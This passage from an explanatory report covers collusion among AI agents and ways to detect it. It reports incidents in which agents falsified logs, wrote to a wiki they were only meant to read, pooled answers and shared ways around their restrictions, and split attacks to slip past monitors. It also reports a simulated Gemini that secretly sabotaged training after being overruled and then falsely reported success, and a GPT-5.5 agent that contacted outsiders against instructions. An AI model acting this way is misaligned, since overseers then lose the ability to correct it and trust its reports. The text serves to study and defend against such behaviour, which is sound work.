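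The two accounts are hard to reconcile on falsified records. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in the traces OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use logs other than these traces, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts. A company that relies on traces should assume that capable agents may be able to alter them, and should keep a separate copy the agents cannot reach.

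### The wiki incident and coordination across test runs

A few weeks earlier, in mid-June 2026, another group of agents had turned an obscure German wiki into a message board. Clark reports that researchers found about 18,000 posts there from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents apparently had a task that involved looking up information on the web, and were supposed to be able to read pages but not write to them. They found a way to write anyway, then asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions.

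Activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out. OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident" and says it is working on rules for when to disclose such cases. The posts show that agents collaborated to cheat, but without the agents' traces, outsiders cannot tell how many agents took part or why each one joined. The case makes it less likely that the July message board was a fluke in one cybersecurity test, though both cases involve the same company.

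According to Anderson, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced in August 2026 that, during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressured an open-source software maintainer to accept malicious code. Copies of the model in different test runs, which testers had expected to work separately, also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created. Anderson considers this less serious than the Hugging Face attack. He suspects that Anthropic trains its models to work together much as OpenAI does, but nobody has confirmed that this caused the behaviour.

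Such coordination can distort test results. Suppose ten agents attempt the same task, one solves it, and the other nine find its solution in a public repository. An evaluator who treats the runs as independent would record a success rate of 100%, even though perhaps only one in ten could have solved the task alone. OpenAI's evaluators faced the same risk because agents with identical tasks formed teams on the message board.

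### Crime directed by people, and the question of financial fraud

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a different kind of case, because the hackers, a group known as GTG-1002, instructed the Claude agents to carry out the misconduct. Anthropic's monitoring failed when the hackers divided the work among the agents. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents openly discussed cheating and stolen credentials in their traces, so a monitor that read one trace at a time would have had a better chance of noticing.

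None of these cases is a confirmed financial fraud against real victims. Hugging Face was a real victim, and the agents deceived it in places, but they wanted information about a test, and neither Wijk and colleagues nor OpenAI describes them taking anyone's money. This does not rule out that agents have jointly defrauded people without human direction, since the two investigations followed the agents involved in one incident and did not set out to look for financial fraud elsewhere.

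To confirm such a fraud, investigators would need evidence of a victim's loss and traces complete enough to show that no person had ordered it. A victim would usually have only the evidence of loss. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but OpenAI held the records of what the agents had been told to do.

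## Detecting collusion and shared errors from results

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read the agents' traces because OpenAI had kept them and agreed to share them. A competition authority investigating online sellers usually has only their prices and sales, and a company that hires an outside agent service may see only the finished work. Several detection methods need only these results.

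### Price screens

Competition authorities use statistical tests called screens to search market data for patterns a cartel might leave. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) links the growing interest in screens to a drop in applications from cartel members offering to confess in return for leniency. These applications fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020.

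One common screen flags prices that vary unusually little, since cartels tend to keep prices stable. But prices also stay stable when costs and demand are stable. This screen would have flagged the Gemini sellers in Lee's experiment that never changed their price, though they may have misunderstood the market rather than colluded. It can also miss a cartel that has price wars, as the theory of hidden price cuts predicts some will.

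Another screen flags sellers whose prices rise and fall together when neither costs nor demand explains the movement. Competition Policy International's *Developments in Cartel Screening* warns that the pattern may come from coincidence or from tacit collusion, which it describes as legal. An authority can also overlook an innocent cause, such as a local festival that raises demand for every hotel in town.

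Authorities also look for prices that don't follow costs, for example when wholesale prices fall and shop prices don't. But a shop may still be selling stock that it bought at the old price. A cartel that agrees on a fixed markup will also pass this screen, because its prices follow costs exactly. In the simulated markets of Fish and Lee, costs never changed, so this screen could not have detected collusion there.

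The OECD concludes that screens rarely provide enough proof of a cartel, and that authorities mostly use them to decide which cases to open or pursue first. In 2018, Brazil's competition authority opened its first investigation based on its screening software.

### When honest bidders move together

Sellers that run on the same AI model may trigger the parallel-movement screen even when they are not colluding. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, each under three prompts, bid in simulated auctions. The agents could not communicate. The researchers removed the part of each bid that the auction's visible features could explain, then measured how closely the remainders moved together for pairs of agents. The average correlation was 0.053 for pairs on the same model (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078) and 0.0001 for pairs on different models.

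The effect is small and depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The figures above are for a temperature of 0.3. At 0.6 and higher, the correlation between agents running the same model was too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

Real bidders can be far more correlated than this. Xu and colleagues analysed 77,684 bids from 39 bidders on Ethereum, a blockchain where specialised firms compete to assemble each block of transactions. A screen would need a correlation threshold of 0.50 to 0.81 to flag no more than 5% of the pairs the researchers treated as honest, depending on how they defined an honest pair. More data would not lower the threshold, because it results from how these bidders behave, not from sampling error. Some of the most correlated pairs, at up to 0.99, were two identities of a single operator, which is lawful.

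These bidders do not use language models, so the threshold could be quite different in a market of AI sellers. It may also be too high for Ethereum, because the researchers counted a pair as honest unless they had reason to think the two shared an operator. Any undiscovered colluders among these pairs would have raised the threshold.

Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to distinguish conspiracies from lawful shared control. When they grouped 40 bidding identities by operator, 23 bidders remained, and a standard measure of market concentration more than tripled. Regulators could also record which model each AI seller runs on.

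### The regret audit

A cartel member could earn more today by undercutting its partners, but it gives up that profit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that estimates this missed profit as a seller's calibrated regret, which is the extra profit per round the seller could have earned by replacing each of its prices with a better one while its rivals' prices stayed the same. COLOSSEUM's team regret, by contrast, measures how much a whole team loses.

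One of their examples, scaled here to pounds, illustrates the calculation. Two sellers offer similar products. Each customer values each product at between £0 and £10, with every amount equally likely, and buys whichever is the better deal, or nothing if both cost too much. Each unit costs the first seller £1 and the second £2. The competitive prices are about £5 and £5.50, but the sellers charge £6 and £6.50. The table shows what the first seller would earn from 1,000 customers at different prices if its rival stayed at £6.50.

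| First seller's price | Units sold | Profit if a unit costs £1 | Profit if a unit costs £3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5.00 | 439 | £1,755 | £878 |
| £5.50 | 389 | £1,749 | £972 |
| £6.00 (actual) | 339 | £1,694 | £1,016 |
| £6.50 | 289 | £1,588 | £1,011 |

At its true cost of £1, the seller would have earned £61 more by charging £5, so its regret is about 6p per customer. If its cost were £3, however, £6 would be the best of these prices and its regret would be zero.

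If a seller uses several prices, the audit finds the best replacement for each one separately. Suppose the first seller can recognise customers with small budgets, and charges them £3 while matching its rival's price of £6.60 for everyone else. No single price would have earned it more, so it would pass a simpler test. The audit would show that it could have earned more by charging £6 whenever it charged £6.60.

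For each round, an auditor needs the price charged, the amount sold and the probability that the seller's algorithm would choose each possible price. It also needs a plausible range for the seller's cost. It doesn't need the seller's code, its messages or its rivals' prices.

The probabilities help the auditor estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. If the algorithm charges £5 in one round out of ten, the auditor multiplies the sales in those rounds by ten and enters zero for the rest. The average is then right in the long run, but each estimate depends on a few heavily weighted rounds. This is why the audit needs so much data. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, prove that the following number of rounds is enough:

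T ≥ 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

- k is the number of possible prices and P is the highest.
- r is the regret the auditor tolerates. A seller with regret of r or less should pass, and one with regret of 2r or more should fail.
- α is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict in either of those cases.
- π is the smallest probability with which the seller chooses any price it uses.

With five possible prices up to £10, a tolerated regret r of 50p, a 5% chance of error and a smallest probability of 5%, the formula gives 61 million rounds, or 116 years at one price a minute. Even that would not be enough to catch the cartel in the example, because its regret is only 6p. r would have to be 3p, which requires 278 times as many rounds. The formula guarantees accuracy in the worst case, so less data may often be enough in practice. Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge that the method mainly suits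 online markets with very frequent sales.

### What a seller can hide from the audit

Passing the audit shows that a seller's prices were close to the most profitable response to the market for at least one cost in the auditor's range, but that may not be the seller's true cost. In simulations by Hartline, Wang and Zhang, two Q-learning sellers usually settled on the example's prices of £6 and £6.50, in the same scaled units. The auditor's estimate of the first seller's regret was about £120 per 1,000 customers at its true cost of £1, but only £30 if its cost could have been £3. With a threshold of £60, the seller would fail an audit that used its true cost and pass one that allowed for a cost of £3, although nobody had programmed it to pretend that its costs were higher.

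Auditing one seller is not enough either. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that when one seller uses an algorithm that keeps its own calibrated regret low, a rival can choose a strategy that leaves both with prices above the competitive level. Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that the rival would fail the audit, because the two sellers cannot both have low regret at such prices, so a regulator has to audit every seller. Auditing each participant separately can still miss collusion. Xu and colleagues show that bidders whose bids move together can reduce an auctioneer's revenue, even though each bidder's own record looks no more suspicious than an honest bidder's.

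Sellers that merely misjudge the market can also fail the audit. Lee's Gemini sellers, whose prices did not move, earned so little that their regret would have been high whether or not they were colluding. Hartline and colleagues accept such false positives because pricing algorithms with low regret are easy to obtain. A language model that always charges the same price also provides no evidence of how much it would have sold at other prices. The 2025 version of the audit assumes the worst about prices the seller never tried, so this seller would probably fail even if its price were competitive.

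### Fines and a written ban in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* tested whether automatic penalties based on public data could reduce collusion while a market was running. Two language-model firms each decided how much of two products to make, and prices fell as their total output rose. Each firm could make one product for $40 and the other for $50, but the cheaper product was different for each firm. The firms could not exchange messages and were told to maximise long-run profit, which gave them an incentive to collude. The paper studied market division, a form of collusion in which each firm concentrates on its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival.

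The experiment compared firms with no rules, firms with a written ban on collusion in their prompts, and firms under automatic enforcement. In the third group, a simple program with fixed thresholds watched for four signals:

- both firms changed their output sharply in the same direction
- the firms' quantities stayed close together for several rounds
- one firm dominated the market for a product
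- a firm concentrated on one product

The program first warned any firm that triggered it. If the pattern continued, the program fined the firm 35%, then 75%, then 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum fine of $200. The final penalty was suspension from the market for several rounds. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by returning to a more competitive pattern. In every round, each firm's prompt included a notice of its status and advice on how to recover.

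The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matching and mixed pairs.

| | Severe collusion | Average collusion score (0–4) | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.10 | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 | 76,711 |
| Automatic enforcement | 5.6% | 1.82 | 66,815 |

The ban named market division explicitly and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms, but it made little difference on average. The average score for pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms even rose from 2.93 to 3.60, though with only 15 runs per condition this could be chance. The threat of penalties was not enough by itself under automatic enforcement either, since the program acted in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

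In the earlier study by Lin and colleagues on which the experiment is based, each firm would earn about $1,444 a round by competing and $1,800 by dividing the market completely, so collusion gains a firm $356 a round. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, which makes collusion unprofitable once the chance of a fine reaches about 56%. At the 100% rate, a 20% chance is enough. A written ban without penalties doesn't reduce the gain.

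The results probably overstate how much enforcement would help customers. The collusion score depends only on market domination and specialisation, which are also two of the signals that trigger fines, and firms received notices to diversify. The firms may simply have learned to avoid what the program measured. With Lin's numbers, each firm could make 30 units of each product. The price would be $70, the same as under complete market division and higher than the competitive $63, and each firm would earn $1,500. The program might detect that their quantities were close together, but the final score would show no collusion.

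The experiment also didn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the repeated notices. Running it again with the notices but no fines would separate the two. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) bases its penalties on prices instead, and applies them mainly when prices stay above the competitive level. This avoids the problem of firms that diversify but still overcharge. However, a real regulator would first have to estimate the competitive price.

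### How to test for shared errors

Suppose two agents sort invoices into four categories and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of invoices. If each also picks at random among the three wrong categories, they choose the same one a third of the time. They should give the same wrong answer on about 13 invoices in 1,000. The number would usually fall between 6 and 21 by chance, so 60 would be strong evidence that the errors are not independent.

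A high number of identical wrong answers does not show that two agents copied each other. Suppose two agents independently sort 1,000 invoices into four categories, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors were spread evenly across the invoices and the wrong categories, they should give the same wrong answer about 13 times. If instead half the invoices are so clear that both agents always get them right, and each agent is right on 60% of the rest, the number rises to about 27. If 70% of each agent's errors also fall into one especially tempting category, with the rest split evenly between the other two, it rises to about 43. It is fairer to compare the pair with other pairs of equally accurate agents on the same invoices.

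The answer key may also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven exam questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. For six of the questions, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. A company should therefore check the key before it investigates the agents.

To find the cause, the company can give the agents the same invoices again, changing one thing each time. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

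| Same wrong answer, per 1,000 invoices | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can see each other's work | 90 | 50 |
| Agents work separately | 60 | 20 |

Separating the agents removes 30 shared errors in each column, which suggests copying or persuasion. Giving one agent a different model removes 40 in each row, which suggests a cause the two copies shared, such as their training. The 20 that remain may come from difficult invoices, tempting categories or training that the different models share. If both agents read the same forged delivery note, neither change would help, so the company would also have to give one of them a separate source.

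The comparison works only if the agents remain about equally accurate, because a less accurate agent has more errors to share. Cutting the channel must also mean cutting off shared files and memory, since OpenAI's agents communicated through a store of software packages. The replacement model must be truly different. In the study by Kim, Garg and colleagues, two Meta models, one built from the other, chose the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

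Using a different provider may not be enough either. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between different models' bids, but they cite a forecasting study in which the errors of three independently developed models were correlated at 0.77 to 0.78. A company therefore needs to run the test on its own kind of task.

### Checking outputs against outside evidence

Verifying an output means comparing it with evidence the agents did not produce. To verify "delivery confirmed", the company could check the courier's own record or have a person look in the storeroom. This catches a false statement whether the buyer lied, made a mistake or copied one, so the company can stop the payment before it knows the cause.

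The main drawback is that each check takes time, so the company can usually check only a sample. If 2% of invoices are false, checking 50 at random gives a 64% chance of finding at least one, and checking 150 gives a 95% chance. At ten minutes each, 150 checks take 25 hours.

Additional models are cheaper checkers than people, but less independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but it was often outvoted.

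### Planting problems with known answers

A company can also slip false orders into the checker's normal work and count how many the checker catches. This tests the checker directly, including whether it still reads the orders. If the checker and the buyer have agreed to pass every order under £5,000, a planted false order for £3,000 will go through. A random sample of real orders might contain no false ones, so reviewing it could miss the agreement.

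Someone has to write realistic test invoices, keep them out of the accounts and make sure that none are paid. Even if the checker catches 50 out of 50 planted invoices, its true miss rate on similar invoices could still be as high as about 6%.

Agents may also behave better if they recognise a test, as some in DeepMind's swarm may have done. If agents share notes, one that recognises a planted invoice could warn the rest, so the company should vary the cases and avoid obvious labels.

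The most serious weakness of planted problems is that they cover only the mistakes their author thought of. If a model writes the false invoices and a copy of it checks them, the test may contain only errors the model already recognises. A person who does not know that "1.250" can mean 1,250 in continental Europe would not think to plant that error either. Past failures that came to light through bank refunds or suppliers' complaints are a better source of test cases, because they include mistakes the agents and their supervisors have already missed.

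## Detecting misbehaviour from messages, interaction patterns and model internals

Checks on results can find a false invoice only after an agent has sent it. A company that can also see its agents' messages, the links between the agents or the calculations inside their models may be able to catch a scheme while the agents are still planning it.

### Models that read messages

A message monitor is usually another language model with a prompt. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested one on simulated committees of three to eight agents, which discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 of the runs, some agents were instructed to secretly push the committee towards the option the evidence did not support. The monitor read the public conversation and answered whether each agent was secretly coordinating with others. Its suspicion score was the probability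 it gave to "yes". The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the runs without collusion would trigger it.

At that threshold, a monitor running on Mistral-Small-24B caught 25% of the attempts before the vote, and one running on Qwen3-14B caught 10%. Both are small models, so a stronger model might do better.

Both monitors had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it. AUROC, a common measure of detectors, is the probability that a randomly chosen guilty case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the vote, even a simple rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option scored 0.99. A published score may therefore depend on evidence that arrives too late to prevent the harm.

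In 57% of the attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the group's secret choice before the vote, so the monitors often had little evidence to read. A classifier that knew which option every message supported caught only 5% of attempts. The wording of the messages must contain other clues, because Mohsin and Rahman's own monitors caught more than 5%, the figure they treat as an upper bound for monitors that read text.

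Hidden signals are also hard to spot. In *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026), monitors that flagged 5% of ordinary agents caught only 17% to 45% of the covert exchanges between agents instructed to find a secret partner.

### One agent's trace or the whole group's

Suppose the purchasing team needs human approval for orders over £5,000, and three copies of the buyer each order £4,000 worth of chairs from the same supplier. A monitor that reads one trace at a time finds each order acceptable. It has to read all three traces together to detect that the copies have ordered £12,000 worth of chairs without human approval.

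Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a similar weakness by splitting an attack among several copies of a model. According to Mohsin and Rahman's summary, the attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. Anderson writes that, to his knowledge, all current monitoring protocols assess agents individually. The hackers who divided their espionage campaign among Claude agents exploited the same gap.

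Reading more of the conversation is not always enough. Kaushik and colleagues also tested monitors that kept notes on earlier messages, but these were no better at catching agents that had received no advice on how to signal. A monitor that reads everything also has far more text to process and may overlook a brief exchange.

Agents' private reasoning can be more revealing than their messages, as it was in the Hugging Face attack. But developers may lose this advantage if they use a monitor to penalise misconduct during training. Anderson warns that if misconduct still leads to high rewards, training will push agents to do it more subtly, or even to collude in hiding it from the monitor.

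### How graph detectors work

Graph detectors look at how agents influence one another as well as at what they write. The details vary, but Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, describe a recent version that works roughly as follows:

1. Each agent becomes a node. A language model converts its role, memory, tools and past interactions into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their meaning.
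2. Each channel through which one agent can read another's messages becomes an edge.
3. When a new message arrives, the detector converts it into a vector too and adds it to the recipient's node.
4. A graph neural network updates each node using its neighbours' vectors. Each layer of the network represents one round of communication, so two layers are enough for a message to the buyer to affect the payment agent through the checker.
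5. A second network, trained only on normal runs, tries to reconstruct the updated vectors. The size of its error is the anomaly score, because the network should be worse at reconstructing patterns it has not seen.
6. If the score for any agent or for the whole group exceeds a threshold, SAIGuard blocks the message or asks the sender to write it again.

SAIGuard sets its threshold using the errors in normal runs. Suppose five such errors are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Their median is 1.0, and the median distance from that value is 0.1. The threshold is then 1.0 + 3 × 1.4826 × 0.1 = 1.44, so SAIGuard would stop a message with a score of 1.6. The factor 1.4826 makes the median distance comparable to a standard deviation. Replacing the 3 with a lower number would catch more attacks but also stop more harmless messages.

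Four detectors from 2025 established this approach. G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples of normal and attacked groups, then isolates the agents it suspects. BlindGuard and GUARDIAN do not need labelled attacks, and GUARDIAN also tracks how a conversation changes from round to round. SentinelAgent builds its graph from the agents' actions as they happen and adds a language model to supervise them.

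### How well graph detectors work

Shi and colleagues compared SAIGuard with two of these detectors and with XG-Guard, a later one that also needs no labelled attacks. Each group had eight agents, and three of the agents or messages were under attack. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by the group's accuracy on its task, both averaged over four topologies.

| Defence | Malicious prompts | Attacks through tools | Poisoned memory | Altered messages | Average | Task accuracy |
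|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 54.1 | 51.2 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 63.8 |
| BlindGuard | 12.5 | 28.1 | 39.8 | 0.8 | 20.3 | 76.1 |
| G-Safeguard | 9.4 | 18.1 | 39.7 | 2.3 | 17.4 | 79.5 |
| XG-Guard | 9.1 | 17.5 | 39.0 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 80.1 |
| SAIGuard | 8.5 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 89.8 |

XG-Guard did about as well as G-Safeguard, so labelled attacks don't seem essential. That matters because a company can't collect examples of an attack nobody has tried yet. SAIGuard had the best results, but its own developers ran the comparison, and most of its lead comes from the poisoned-memory results. Without them, its average would be 6.0%, compared with 9.0% for XG-Guard. The comparison did not include GUARDIAN or SentinelAgent, so it doesn't establish how they rank.

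SAIGuard also had the lowest rate of successful attacks in groups of 20, 50 and 80 agents, while XG-Guard's performance was unstable. *PropGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival system, argues that existing graph detectors depend on a particular task or topology and work poorly on new ones. A company should therefore retest its detector whenever it changes which agents can message which others.

Detectors may also score well because the tests are easy. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) points out that the attackers in earlier tests wrote in a way that clearly set them apart from honest agents. Detectors that compare the meaning of messages become unreliable when malicious messages resemble ordinary ones. The two also become harder to tell apart as honest agents repeat a false claim. This happens faster in densely connected groups, so a detector has to act early.

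These detectors have mostly been tested on deliberate attacks. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent failures, notes that the published tests of G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN and SentinelAgent do not focus on innocent faults such as out-of-date information. The detectors would probably miss the buyer's false "delivery confirmed", because it looks like every true confirmation the buyer has sent. A graph detector also needs a complete list of channels. A graph of the channels OpenAI intended for its test agents would have left out their message board in the package store.

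### Comparing agents' activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes text. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in these numbers, such as one that appears when the model is lying. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for collusion across a group of agents.

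Researchers trained a probe to separate the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. The training data came from committees of four agents that discussed 50 scenarios in 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law. Each scenario ran once with only honest agents and once with a pair instructed to steer the vote secretly. The probe gives each agent a suspicion score, and the researchers tried several ways of combining the four scores.

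Suppose four agents have scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.0. One method uses only the highest score, 2.1, which is enough if a single agent stands out. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. It looks for a pair that differs from the rest, and assumes there are exactly two colluders. A third method ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are. No method was best for every model and task.

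Rose and colleagues then applied the trained detectors, without retraining, to six new kinds of scenario, including sabotaged code reviews, stock manipulation and slanted news. The detectors still ranked collusive runs above honest ones much more often than chance. But for Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even that false-positive rate is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs, and a detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 8%. The results were much better for a card game in which two players secretly coordinated their bets, where the best method scored 0.99 to 1.00 on all four models.

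The detectors did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one test, pairs of agents had to approve or reject each other's work but could not send each other enough information to check it properly. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improper approvals may have been poor judgement rather than collusion.

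Messages might not have helped either, since the agents wrote about coordinating in only 2 of the 229 rounds labelled as collusive. But in other episodes from the same kind of experiment, Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, while a simple word-based classifier scored 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly. A company that can afford both methods therefore has a reason to use both.

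### Do probes detect the decision or the instruction?

In the committees that Rose and colleagues used for training, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction, even if it could not detect whether the agent intended to follow it. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused. A probe trained in the same way as Rose and colleagues' scored 0.46 and could not distinguish colluders from refusers. Mohsin and Rahman's rebuilt version of AcMAS, another published detector, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

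Next, they trained a probe with refusers among its innocent examples. It caught 86% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1% and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But the refusers' prompts contained a note that they had declined, which the probe could have detected. When the researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the model's input, the score for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Some of the fall may be because the probe was never trained on activations from prompts without this material.

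A different probe was better at detecting the decision itself. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts that left them free to join the scheme or refuse, then trained the probe to distinguish agents that joined from those that refused. It scored 0.73 after they removed the instruction. Its best version detected 45% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its most common mistake was to flag agents that were coordinating honestly in private.

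A probe that recognises only instructions is of little use to a company that can read its agents' prompts. It could still help if an attacker had slipped an instruction into an agent's input, and it might also catch a model that had learned a collusive goal in training. Mohsin and Rahman trained such a goal into a model, and the probe that had mainly recognised instructions separated that model's agents from honest ones almost perfectly (0.995). However, at the old alarm threshold, it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms in this test but caught only 14% of the collusive runs.

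All these methods need the activations of every agent they check. A company can record them if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, but only the provider can record those of a closed model. If the buyer, the checker and the payment agent run on closed models from three providers, no provider can compare the activations of all three without the others' cooperation. Each model also needs its own probe, because different models represent the same information differently.

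### When most alarms are false

Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 agent conversations are collusive. A detector with 90% recall catches 90 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 innocent conversations, so fewer than 2% of the conversations it flags are collusive. Checking all 5,085 at ten minutes each would take about 850 hours.

The table applies the same calculation to published results.

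| Detector | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Mistral message monitor, Mohsin and Rahman | 1% | 25 | 999 | 2.4% |
| Best method on new scenarios, Rose and colleagues | 1% | 38 | 999 | 3.7% |
| Free-choice probe, Mohsin and Rahman | 1% | 45 | 999 | 4.3% |
| Free-choice probe, Mohsin and Rahman | 0.1% | 24 | 100 | 19% |
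| Probe trained with refusers, Mohsin and Rahman | 1% | 86 | 999 | 7.9% |
| Probe trained with refusers, Mohsin and Rahman | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% means missing more collusion, but it saves about 150 hours of checking if each alarm takes ten minutes to check. The monitor that banned accounts in the fraud simulation had an easier task, because about one in eleven accounts belonged to a fraudster.

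Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, can be misleadingly high in a laboratory for the same reason. It was 98.4% in one of SAIGuard's tests. If three in eight of the test messages were malicious, like the share of attacks in each group, the false-positive rate was about 1%. If one message in 1,000 were malicious, only about 9% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

False-positive rates can also change in use. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from committee votes to code reviews without adjusting its threshold, the rate rose from the intended 1% to 2.5%. Moving a probe from code reviews to committee votes raised it to 4.0%. A company can reset the threshold without any examples of collusion by using its own conversations, but it first has to be reasonably sure that they are honest.

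A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it has the same 90% recall and 5% false-positive rate as the first detector in the invented example, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. Then 81 true alarms and about 250 false ones remain, so about one alarm in four is correct. Two language models that read the same messages are unlikely to make independent errors, so comparing a suspicious approval with the courier's record would probably help more than adding a second model.

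### Reports from other agents

An honest agent may notice things that an outside monitor misses, so a company can also ask its agents to report one another. Kaushik and colleagues told the ordinary agents in their experiment to flag suspicious behaviour, but none did in 540 trials. In some trials there was little to notice, because many of the agents looking for a partner were too cautious to signal. In others, pairs found each other in full view of the honest agents. The whistleblowers in DeepMind's swarm objected without being asked, but the cheating they saw was much more obvious.

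Peer reporting could still deter collusion. An agent that does not know which peers would collude risks approaching an honest one. If each peer has a one in four chance of reporting an approach, independently of the others, an agent that approaches five peers has a 76% chance of being reported. But copies of one model may all react the same way, so the true chance could be close to 0% or close to 100%.

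The reports have to reach someone who can act while the agents are still working, which DeepMind's feedback channel did not do. Each report should also cite a specific message in a log that agents cannot edit. Otherwise, a colluding buyer could protect itself by accusing the checker first.

The company also has to decide where agents may send their reports. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the agent found the evidence and sent it to the lawyer handling the closure. It later warned investors too, although the founder had told it to stop. Such a report could do serious damage if it were mistaken, and an agent with an approved internal channel would have less reason to contact outsiders.

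### AI auditors that protect other models

Companies that use AI to monitor agents also need to know whether it will report honestly on other models. Lynch and colleagues found models that mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, and they list protecting another model as one of the motives. A monitor that did this could hide misconduct it had detected.

One of their simulations shows how a model might act on such a motive. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional project that altered another model's internal workings during training. In the scenario, Gemini had objected that the next step would remove the other model's ability to say that it withdrew its consent, but the project leader overruled it. Gemini then secretly replaced the data for that step with zeros, so the training ran without making the planned change. It reported that the run had succeeded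 and did not mention the replacement.

Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 made one hidden intervention in 20 runs, and the other ten models made none in 200, though most of them sometimes blocked or changed the work openly. Nobody had told the models to sabotage anything, but the scenario gave them a strong reason to object, and the researchers had searched for situations that would produce such failures. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. The results therefore show that a model can deceive its users on another model's behalf, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary audit.

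Gemini admitted the replacement when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary left out any changes. A company can ask an AI auditor similarly specific questions, such as which traces it did not read and which alarms it dismissed. The company should still check some of the answers against the logs, because Gemini's admission came from a single run.

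An auditor can also produce misleading records because it obeys the wrong person. In another run of the simulation with the founder, GPT-5.5 deleted the $35,000 payment from a list of the company's assets when he asked it to. An AI auditor should therefore not take instructions from the people or agents it is auditing, or be able to edit their records.

A company could test the auditor for favouritism by giving it traces with known violations, some from copies of itself and some from other models. Suppose it misses 15% of the violations by its copies but only 5% of those by other models. The company could then repeat the test with the models' names removed. If the gap disappears, the auditor was probably responding to the names. If the gap remains, the auditor may recognise its own writing style, or it may share the blind spots of the model it is checking, as some of the AI analysts in the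 Hugging Face investigation may have done.

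## Finding which agent caused a failure

A company that receives a correct alarm knows that its agents have failed, but not which of them to repair. Suppose a supplier offers the purchasing team 100 chairs at £48 each. The buyer misreads the price as £84 and drafts an order for £8,400 instead of £4,800. The checker approves the order without opening the quote, and the payment agent pays. The company has overpaid by £3,600, and all three agents contributed to the overpayment.

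### The decisive error

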